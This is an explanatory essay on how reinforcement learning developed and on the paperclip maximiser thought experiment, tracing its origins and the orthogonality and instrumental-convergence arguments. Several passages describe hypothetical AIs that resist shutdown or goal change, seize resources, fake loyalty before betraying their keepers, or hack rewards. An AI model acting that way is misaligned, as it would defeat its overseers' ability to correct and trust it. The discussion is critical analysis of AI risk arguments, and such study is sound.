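# Why concern about AI safety rose with reinforcement learning, and the paperclip maximiser behind it

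## What reinforcement learning is and when it became mainstream

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and a training procedure then adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots and industrial control for decades. It became prominent between about 2013 and 2017, when it produced programs that played video games and the board game Go as well as strong human players, and again from late 2024, when AI companies began using it at scale to make language models better at solving problems.

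RL is also of particular interest in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI might do serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field's early writing concerns machines that pursue a goal too well. The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, a 2003 thought experiment about a superintelligence that destroys everything of value to make more paperclips. RL systems are trained to increase an explicit number, which makes them look more like that machine than most software does. Judging how close the resemblance is requires some knowledge of how the training works.

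### Reward, return and policy

RL researchers divide a problem into an agent, which makes the choices, and an environment, which is everything the agent acts on. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. For a chess program, the actions are moves, and the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The rule that picks the next action is called the policy. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, and the agent learns by changing these weights.

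An agent that took the biggest reward on offer at every step would play chess badly, because good moves often pay off late. RL methods therefore aim at the return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses to set how much later rewards count. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the agent can either collect 5 now or collect nothing now, nothing at the next step and 10 at the step after that. The delayed reward is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, so the agent does better to wait. If γ is 0.7, the same 10 is worth only 4.9, so the agent does better to take the 5.

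In ordinary programming, a person writes down the steps. In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, people supply examples of the right answer and the system learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the designer decides how behaviour is scored, and the system searches through many attempts for behaviour that scores well. RL can therefore find methods that no teacher knew, but the designer cannot be sure in advance what the system will learn. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

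A programmer could build a planner that contains an explicit description of checkmate and searches for moves that lead to it. In much of RL, by contrast, the reward is outside the network and affects it by changing its weights, and no line of code in the finished network specifies its goal.

Reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that any goal or purpose can be expressed as getting the most total reward, on average, from a stream of single numbers. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, but does not confirm or refute it outright. It is therefore safer to treat reward as a useful way of writing down many goals than as a definition of what a goal is.

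### Atari and Go

RL had one famous success long before its first boom: TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in the 1990s. Attempts to repeat this success in chess, Go and checkers went less well. According to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore.

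Mnih and colleagues worked at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought the following year. They trained neural networks to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an old home console. The input was the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The output was one number for each possible joystick action, an estimate of the return that would follow from taking it. After an action, the training procedure compared the network's estimate with a target:

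target = r + γ × (highest estimate for the next screen)

It then moved the estimate a little towards the target. With enough repetition, this rule spreads value backwards from a reward to the actions that led to it. In the example above, the estimate settles at 10 for the action that earns the reward, 9 for the action before it and 8.1 for the one before that. To make the agent try different actions, the researchers had it act entirely at random at first. They lowered the share of random actions to one in ten over the first million frames and kept it there for the rest of the 10 million frames of training.

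The reward was the change in the game score, but the researchers counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1 so that the same settings would suit all seven games. They accepted that this would prevent the agent from telling a large gain from a small one. They gave the agent no rules or hints about strategy. The agent beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

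In 2015 the team published a larger test, on 49 games, in the journal *Nature*. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that the system, now known as DQN, did better than earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of the games and reached more than 75% of a professional player's level on more than half. One example is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball slipped behind it and knocked out bricks from the back. Nobody had programmed that strategy; DQN found it during training because breaking bricks raised the score and the tunnel was an efficient way to break them.

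These results were limited, since DeepMind trained a new network for each game and a few games remained unsolved for years. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, dates success across a set of 57 Atari games to 2020. The training method was general, though. With it, networks learned skilled play from raw pixels, guided only by the score.

Go was a harder target because it has far too many possible games to search through. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo won 4–1, The Jakarta Post (2016) reported. Lee won only the fourth game, in which commentators singled out his brilliant move 78 and the program's mistake on the next move, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). Discover's *Go, Go AlphaGo* reported that experts had considered even 2030 an optimistic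 date for such a result.

AlphaGo relied less purely on RL than the Atari player did. It combined neural networks with tree search, a method that plays out possible continuations before choosing a move. DeepMind also trained it to imitate moves from human games before having it improve by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and played even better.

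### How developers train a language model

The language models that most people now mean by "AI" also start from imitation. Developers first train a neural network on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This stage, called pretraining, involves no reward and no trial and error, since the right answer is whatever the human author wrote next.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods for this. One is further imitation, this time of examples of good answers. The other two are forms of RL that differ in where the reward comes from.

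In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, with its prediction serving as the reward. RLHF suits qualities that are easier to recognise than to define, such as helpfulness or tone. Its weakness is that the reward is only an estimate of what people would approve of.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's work. In the usual setup, as Barber and Denain describe it for the research group Epoch AI, the model receives a task and a set of permitted actions, such as running code or clicking buttons. A grader scores each attempt, and training then strengthens whatever the successful attempts had in common. A typical task is fixing a bug in a software project, and the grader checks whether the project's tests pass. The terms from the Atari work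 apply fairly well here. The model is the policy, its text and button presses are its actions, and the reward often arrives only once, at the end.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

RLHF had been standard for some time when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released o1 in September 2024. It was an early reasoning model, meaning one trained with RL to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, on the AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI ran o1 with the largest allowance of computing power for each answer, so the gap reflects both the training and the longer time spent on each problem. The more important finding was probably that accuracy kept rising as OpenAI used more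 computing power for RL, which gave every competitor a reason to do the same.

OpenAI published few details of its method. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its own at length in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In the most informative experiment, R1-Zero, the researchers applied RL to a model straight from pretraining, without first training it on the usual examples of good answers. They rewarded correct final answers and a layout that separated the reasoning from the answer, but they did not score the reasoning itself.

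The procedure compared the model with itself. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and each attempt received a score relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 attempts out of 16 are right and each right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25. The right attempts then get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model has nothing to learn from, so developers look for tasks that it solves only some of the time.

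Over about 10,400 such training steps, accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew much longer. The model increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" jumped. The researchers did not program any of this behaviour; they wrote that "we simply provide it with the right incentives". R1-Zero is cleaner evidence than o1 of what RL can add, because it started from a known model and learned from a published reward. But that pretrained model had already absorbed a vast amount of human writing, and it could solve nearly a sixth of the problems before RL began.

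R1-Zero's output was also awkward to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore alternated RL with training the model to imitate good examples. The final round of RL combined rewards based on checkable answers with preference-based rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the reward as written without doing what its designers wanted.

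### How large a part RL plays in 2026

By 2026 RL was a routine part of building a leading model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes it as the second stage of training. Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. An industry now supplies tasks for this training. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business and heard typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. They also cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on tasks and the simulated software they run in.

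RL's share of the computing power used in training is harder to determine, because the leading companies do not publish a breakdown. The best public accounts come from other developers, and they differ widely. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured every stage in the making of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the larger reasoning model, the final stages, which were mostly RL, took about 8% of the processor hours in the finished training run. RL's share was closer to a sixth when experiments and failed runs across the whole project were included. The reasoning model's final stages also used 17 times as much energy as those of the ordinary chat version, mainly because the model had to write out many long attempts. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a commercial coding model whose later training, most notably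 a 20-fold increase in RL, used more computing power than pretraining the underlying model. Most leading models probably fall between these two, and RL's share has been growing.

RL was conspicuous in the years when AlphaGo made headlines, and it is conspicuous again now, but the concern about AI is older than these systems. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if we use a machine we cannot effectively interfere with, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. That was 53 years before DeepMind's Atari player, and the paperclip maximiser predates that player by ten years. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) quotes Wiener's warning, but also comes close to attributing the concern to RL. It calls RL systems very powerful optimisers and places their tendency to optimise at the heart of certain long-term fears about AI. RL agents cannot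 have been the source of the idea, though they may have caused the concern to spread, or may only have provided an example of it.

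## The paperclip maximiser and where it came from

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, introduced the paperclip maximiser in print in a six-page conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It appears in two short passages of a broader discussion of superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He did not specify what such an intellect would run on, allowing for networked computers or even laboratory-grown brain tissue.

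Bostrom first mentioned paperclips in a list of ways in which a superintelligence would differ from other inventions, one of which was that it need not have humanlike motives. It might serve humanity with no wish to rebel, he wrote, or its only goal might be "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he explained how a well-meaning team of programmers might create such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine would then turn first the whole Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

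The resistance follows from an argument that Bostrom called elementary. Suppose a machine has the top goal X and considers rewriting itself to pursue Y. It judges the change by how much X will result. Pursuing Y would produce less X, so the machine keeps its original goal. Bostrom offered this mainly as reassurance, because a superintelligence that starts out friendly would stay friendly for the same reason. He noted that the argument need not apply to people, who have competing drives and often no identifiable top goal, so he recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit, declared top goal to ensure that the argument would apply to it.

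Bostrom never mentioned reward, reinforcement or any other kind of training. He assumed that designers would choose a goal and write it into the machine. In modern reinforcement learning (RL), a developer who wanted to follow his advice would have no obvious place to put the friendly goal.

The rest of the paper is more hopeful than its reputation suggests. Bostrom thought designers might not need to spell out every detail of a goal, because they could ask the superintelligence to work out what they meant. He also concluded that the safest course was probably to build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could help prevent other disasters, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology.

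### What exactly the machine maximises

Bostrom gave no formal definition. One comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*. Yudkowsky was among the first people to work full-time on the risks of advanced AI, at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He defines an expected paperclip maximiser as an agent that always takes the action it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips existing. More precisely, the agent scores each possible future by adding up how many seconds each paperclip lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. It then compares actions by their average score:

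value of an action = sum over possible futures of (probability of that future, given the action × its score)

This rule makes the machine extreme in two ways. The score is linear, so the billionth paperclip counts as much as the first and the machine never has enough. The rule also favours long shots. Suppose one plan is certain to produce 1,000 paperclips, and another has a 1% chance of producing a million and otherwise produces none. If all the clips last equally long, the machine chooses the second plan because it yields 10,000 clips on average, although it will fail 99 times out of 100 and no sensible factory manager would choose it.

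Yudkowsky adds that the machine need not be a perfect reasoner. It may be able to examine only a few actions, as long as it always prefers the one it expects to yield the most paperclips.

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a machine might not stop even if its goal were limited to making one million paperclips. If the machine scores 1 when at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, the value of an action is the probability that at least a million exist. After one count, the machine might put that probability at 99.9%. A second count could raise it to 99.99%, a gain of 0.0009. Further checks gain less and less, but the gain never quite reaches zero, because a sensor may be faulty or a clip may have rusted away. Since nothing else affects the score, even a tiny gain is worth any amount of effort. The machine therefore keeps recounting, builds better instruments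 and makes spare clips in case it has miscounted. A goal of exactly a million would rule out the spares but not the recounting.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that the machine's score depends only on that probability. Suppose its designers subtract 0.0002 from the score for every recount. The machine would still make a second count, but a third could gain at most 0.0001, so it would stop there. The designers could also tell it to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Neither repair is complete, because the machine would ignore any harm that the designers forgot to penalise, and a drastic plan can pass a 95% test as easily as a modest one. Still, small penalties for effort are common in engineering. The endless recounting shows that capping the goal does not by itself cap the effort, but it is a weak prediction of how a sensibly built machine would behave.

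### Who thought of it first

Most accounts credit Bostrom with the paperclip maximiser, but Yudkowsky also has a claim to it. The earliest known public mention is a message he sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. He mentioned in passing, without explaining the idea, a purely computational intelligence devoted to making endless paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July, and it was on his website by early August.

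That gap of several months does not show who had the idea first, since Bostrom must have written the paper some time before the conference. He cited Yudkowsky's work twice in it but credited nobody for the paperclips. In a podcast transcribed in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Yudkowsky said that as far as he knew the idea was his, but that "it could still be Bostrom". In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find an even earlier message that he remembered writing.

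LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk has taken place, has changed its account of the idea's origin. The revision history of its *Paperclip Maximizer* entry shows that it first credited Bostrom, then conversations between him and Yudkowsky, and finally Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians.

The March date rests on an informal and incomplete search of old archives, much of it done by an AI model. The search dated the first paperclip discussion on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had founded, to June 2004, but Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, was already arguing about paperclips there on 15 February. An earlier message could therefore still turn up. On present evidence, Yudkowsky was the first to mention the idea in public and Bostrom was the first to explain it. They may have arrived at it separately or in conversation.

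In the same March 2003 thread, Yudkowsky argued that a mind could be extremely capable, permanently hostile and not conscious at all. His example was a version of AIXI with limited computation. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. RL was therefore part of the discussion from the start, but as theory, and no working RL program of the time looked dangerous.

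A year later Yudkowsky distinguished the paperclip machine from the kind of RL that now dominates. The SL4 list was discussing whether a machine spread over great distances would come into conflict with itself as its parts learned different things. Yudkowsky thought not, because in a paperclip machine "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". Learning improves its picture of the world but doesn't change its goal. He guessed that the doubt came from imagining an algorithm such as "reinforcement on neural nets", which does not cleanly separate knowledge from goals. Keith Henson, another member of the list, objected that if a machine thought about what paperclips are for, it might switch from metal to plastic, then to report covers, and finally replace paper with magnetic storage. Yudkowsky replied that the purpose of paperclips would not matter to a mind that wanted only paperclips.

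The reply works for a machine with a separate, fixed goal. It is less convincing for a neural network trained by reward, because the same weights hold both what the system knows and what it pursues, and further training changes both. Such a network may resemble Henson's drifting machine more than Yudkowsky's constant one.

### A wrong goal or a lost one

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from the paperclips. In Bostrom's version, the programmers design the goal system wrongly. Most readers have taken this to mean that people give the machine the wrong goal and it carries it out too well, which specialists now call a failure of outer alignment. The wrong goal can also sound sensible. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* gives the example of a machine told to eliminate cancer, which could succeed at once by vaporising every human. A machine told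 to increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

Yudkowsky says he meant something else. In the 2018 podcast, he said he was worried about a machine ending up with a "randomly rolled" goal that happens to be best satisfied by tiny molecular shapes resembling paperclips. Its developers intended a sensible goal but did not know how to make a powerful system acquire and keep it. This is a failure of inner alignment, in which a system develops an internal goal different from the one its makers intended. LessWrong's entry now uses the term "squiggles" to avoid implying that anyone asked for paperclips.

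He was equally dismissive of the popular version, in which an AI running a paperclip factory takes over the universe. He argued that the first general AI will come from a laboratory that is trying to build one, and that the people there will not be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He recalled that the example began as a reply to people who said humanity should not stand in the way of smarter minds, since whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. Paperclips were an example of an outcome that is worthless even on the most generous view of what might have value.

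The evidence that this was the original meaning is thin, consisting mainly of Yudkowsky's own recollection 15 years later. The March 2003 message mentions paperclips without explaining how a machine would come to have them as a goal. Bostrom's wording is also broader than the usual summary of it, because a mistake in designing a goal system could include building one that fails to keep the intended goal. Yudkowsky blamed careless retelling for the factory, but it appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where an AI managing production in a factory has the explicit goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

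The distinction is useful whatever the two men had in mind in 2003, because the two failures need different remedies. Developers can try to avoid a badly chosen goal by describing what they want more carefully or having the machine ask them, but even a perfect description will not help if they cannot control which goal the system acquires. In RL, the corresponding problems are a reward that measures the wrong thing and a network that learns to pursue something other than what the reward was meant to teach. Researchers have since looked for both in real systems.

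### Wiener, Good and Minsky

Most of the story's elements are older than 2003. Norbert Wiener warned about badly chosen goals in 1960, thinking partly of programs that learned to play games. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to beat Samuel, and Wiener expected learning machines to develop strategies that their programmers did not foresee. RL researchers usually count Samuel's program as an ancestor of their method. Learning machines therefore played some part in the concern long before DeepMind's Atari player, although Wiener's point applies to any machine that acts too fast or too effectively for people to intervene.

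The British mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine could become powerful enough for a trivial goal to matter. According to *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. Each improvement would help them find the next, and they would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. In his paper, Bostrom presents the same idea and suggests that the change from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days.

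How fast such a process would run depends on how much intelligence each round of improvement adds. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls this the key issue and acknowledges that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally. He said in the 2018 podcast that he put much less weight on self-improvement than he would have ten years earlier. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, helped change his mind by becoming superhuman at chess and Go through RL without understanding or redesigning itself. At least for Yudkowsky, RL removed one of the more speculative steps in the paperclip argument, because if ordinary training can produce dangerous abilities, the story no longer needs a machine that rewrites its own code.

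The closest forerunner of the paperclip maximiser is a story usually credited to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In it, a computer given the task of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, takes over all the Earth's resources to build more computers for the job. The encyclopedia entry *Instrumental convergence* places the story beside the paperclip maximiser because the two machines have different goals but both take over the Earth's resources. The story is known only second-hand and has no firm date, so it is hard to tell whether it influenced Bostrom or Yudkowsky. It shows more clearly than the paperclip maximiser that even a worthwhile and entirely abstract goal can lead to this outcome, because searching for a proof requires physical computers.

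### A game, a critique and a standard example

The paperclip maximiser reached a much wider public in 2017 through *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game by Frank Lantz, the director of New York University's Game Center. It is a clicker game, a genre in which the player presses a button to increase a number and then buys improvements that make it increase faster. The player plays as the AI, starts by making paperclips and goes on to take over the planet. Lantz told GamesBeat, in *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, that he had been following the debate about AI safety and thought it would suit the genre perfectly.

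The game's main contribution is that its form matches its subject. Schmalzer argues in *The Ontology of Incremental Games* that games of this kind cast the player as a computer and lead the player to think like one. Someone who plays for an evening learns how easily a rising number can distract them from other considerations, although this fact about people does not show that machines will behave the same way.

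In an interview with PCGamesInsider.biz, Lantz also described an AI that proves its loyalty to its human keepers with gifts such as a cure for cancer and world peace, then abandons them as soon as it can to pursue its one true goal. Helpful behaviour in the game is therefore no evidence of a helpful goal, an idea missing from Bostrom's two passages. Yudkowsky called the game lovely, but thought it reinforced the mistaken picture of a factory AI.

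In December of the same year, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the story to criticise Silicon Valley in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He began with a variant from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, in which an AI assigned to pick strawberries destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that it is technology companies that pursue a single goal with no regard for the consequences. In his view, such an AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its course of action is a good idea. Corporations lack it too, because markets do not reward the people who run them for using it. He concluded that Silicon Valley had imagined unchecked capitalism and mistaken it for superintelligence. AlphaGo Zero did not worry him, because its techniques were of no use for physical tasks such as cooking eggs in a stranger's kitchen.

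The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He accepted the comparison, writing that Facebook's people know friendship matters but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and that a superintelligence might be in a similar position. He rejected the conclusion, arguing that fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, yet nobody infers that fusion power is impossible. He also disputed Chiang's history, because the theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up later.

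Alexander is right that if corporations already pursue narrow goals in ways none of their members would choose, a machine that does the same is easier to believe in. But Chiang also argued that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who proves theorems all day and bothers nobody. Alexander's post does not answer this argument. The paperclip story shows that a single-minded machine is conceivable, but showing that one is likely takes a further argument.

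The comparison with companies also has limits. Bostrom considered it in 2003 and concluded that corporations are not superintelligences, because they are too loosely integrated to count as single intellects and do many things worse than one person can. Regulators and courts can also restrain a company, however imperfectly, whereas the paperclip maximiser is by assumption beyond anyone's control. Chiang has kept to his view, saying in a later interview, excerpted in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism.

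By 2025 and 2026 the paperclip maximiser had become a standard way to introduce AI risk to general readers, and retellings had added details to it. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 profile of Bostrom, describes an AI assigned to improve a paperclip factory's output and quotes his 2003 paper, which contains no such assignment. TDWI's *Paperclips and the End of the World* (2026), written for people who work with data, attributes to Bostrom's 2003 description a machine that resists being switched off and turns human bodies into paperclips. Bostrom did write that a superintelligence could block attempts at interference, but he mentioned neither an off switch nor human atoms. The atoms come from a line associated with Yudkowsky, that the AI neither loves nor hates you but can use your atoms for something else. In both retellings people assign the paperclip goal, which is the version of the story Yudkowsky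 rejects.

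## Why a capable system with an odd goal might be dangerous

The paperclip story is an illustration of a more general argument, which took shape between about 2007 and 2012. In outline, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence does not fix goals. A highly capable system could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake.
2. Resources, survival and an unchanged goal help with almost any final goal, so a capable agent will try to secure all three.
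3. An agent far more capable than people could secure them even if people tried to stop it.
4. Therefore, a far more capable agent with an arbitrary goal is dangerous by default.

Nick Bostrom gave premise 1 its usual form. Premise 2 comes mainly from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and premise 3 draws on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

People still make the argument in much the same form. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports a September interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Hinton warned that an AI may derive subgoals from the goal people give it, and that these could include taking control or getting rid of people. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025), which states the institute's position, adds a claim missing from the list above, that a superintelligence is very likely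 to have the wrong goals. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone has shown that last claim.

### Possible goals and likely goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the first premise the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which would be useful to a machine whether its goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach or to cure diseases. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as a very simple system, which could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

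The traditional objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and act on it. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, which would answer the objection, but Bostrom did not want his argument to depend on Hume. He argued that even if some moral truths move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

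Bostrom's reply works because he defines intelligence narrowly, which seems fair, since the ability to plan is what would make a machine dangerous. Hinton's example in the September interview was an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He said a moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide for their own benefit. But a machine can understand what people meant without adopting it as a goal, and Hinton added that present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal they have.

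Bostrom's thesis, the weak orthogonality thesis, is only about which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible. He warned in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice. A strong version would be that harmful combinations are likely among the systems people actually build. The difference matters because a possible combination may be rare or never built. For example, a chess program that tries to lose is about as easy to write as one that tries to win, but nearly all chess programs try to win.

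The claim that a machine would be dangerous if it had an arbitrary goal needs only the weak thesis, but a forecast that advanced AI will probably be dangerous needs the strong one.

In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan challenged Yudkowsky on this point. He agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but thought this was a flimsy reason to worry, since people are not automatically nice either. He argued that Yudkowsky's conclusion required AIs to have a non-trivial chance of being "dangerously un-nice", which Caplan found plausible only because governments would build such machines on purpose. Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether Caplan doubted that a paperclip maximiser would be dangerous, that one would become much smarter than people, or that anyone would build one by accident. Another reader pointed out that Caplan had already accepted instrumental convergence, which seems to make dangerous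 AI easy to build by accident.

If most goals lead to a struggle over resources, a machine whose goal isn't malicious can still be harmful if that goal leaves out human welfare. This leaves open whether real systems will have such goals and pursue them without restraint. Bostrom expected such goals because he thought simple goals were easier to build in than human values. That was plausible when he imagined programmers writing the goals themselves, but it is less clear for systems that learn from human writing and might pick up human-like goals from it.

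The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the likelihood of bad goals a separate premise. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes Carlsmith as arguing that well-aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to use. This premise is a better foundation than the orthogonality thesis because it is a claim about engineering that evidence can support or undermine.

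### What almost any goal requires

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot whose sole goal is to play chess. The robot resists being switched off because it could then play no more chess. More computing power would help it play, so it breaks into other machines, copies itself and steals resources. Nobody needs to program this behaviour. Omohundro thought it would arise whether the robot ran on neural networks or on logical rules, as long as the robot chose actions that served its goal.

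He also expected self-improving systems to become more consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for every trip without ending up better off. A system that could rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such flaws, and in the limit it would behave like an ideal maximiser. Bostrom was less sure, because removing every inconsistency takes effort and an agent that never meets anyone ready to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping some.

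Bostrom gave the premise its current name, the instrumental convergence thesis. He listed survival, an unchanged goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources as useful means. He argued that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reason to gather resources from the rest of space, since it could use them to build defences or work out better plans. If its space probes could copy themselves, it would only have to build and launch the first one.

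Bostrom noted exceptions too. For example, an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trade with it. He also objected to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, and people can have good reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

The main objection is that a thing can be useful without being worth pursuing. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore seek it, and that they would seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Bostrom's definition moves from the first claim to the second, but the argument for catastrophe depends on the third, which is much stronger. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and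 the law. In 2024 the philosopher Dmitri Gallow made a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence*. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because hoarding would delay the milk.

Both examples show that the premise is too broad, but neither applies to the paperclip maximiser. Thorstad does not rob banks because he has other values, which the paperclip maximiser by assumption lacks. The milk errand is short, whereas making as many paperclips as possible never ends. The premise is therefore much more convincing for open-ended goals that leave out human welfare than for goals in general.

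A separate dispute is over whether a rational agent must preserve its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that it need not, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so never fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. This may be right about what counts as irrational, but it would not change how a paperclip maximiser behaves. The machine still has its old goal while it is deciding, and abandoning it looks like a mistake by that goal.

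### Whether people could stop it

An agent that wants resources is dangerous only if it can take them. In support of the third premise, MIRI argues that progress in AI will not stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human in three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can also enlarge an AI by adding more processors, whereas the birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be.

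These facts make superhuman ability plausible, but they do not show that one system could overpower everyone else. A program can practise Go millions of times under fixed rules, but it cannot practise seizing control of a country that way. Caplan accepted instrumental convergence but rejected this part of the argument because he saw no good reason to expect very rapid gains in capability. Rival AIs of similar ability might also restrain one another. Bostrom acknowledged that competition complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understood, and his most confident claims concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

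The second and third premises also depend on each other, since trying to seize power is worthwhile only if it has a fair chance of success. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses decision theory and finds that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may predict little by itself, because one cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The argument therefore applies least to weak systems, which are the safest for researchers to test.

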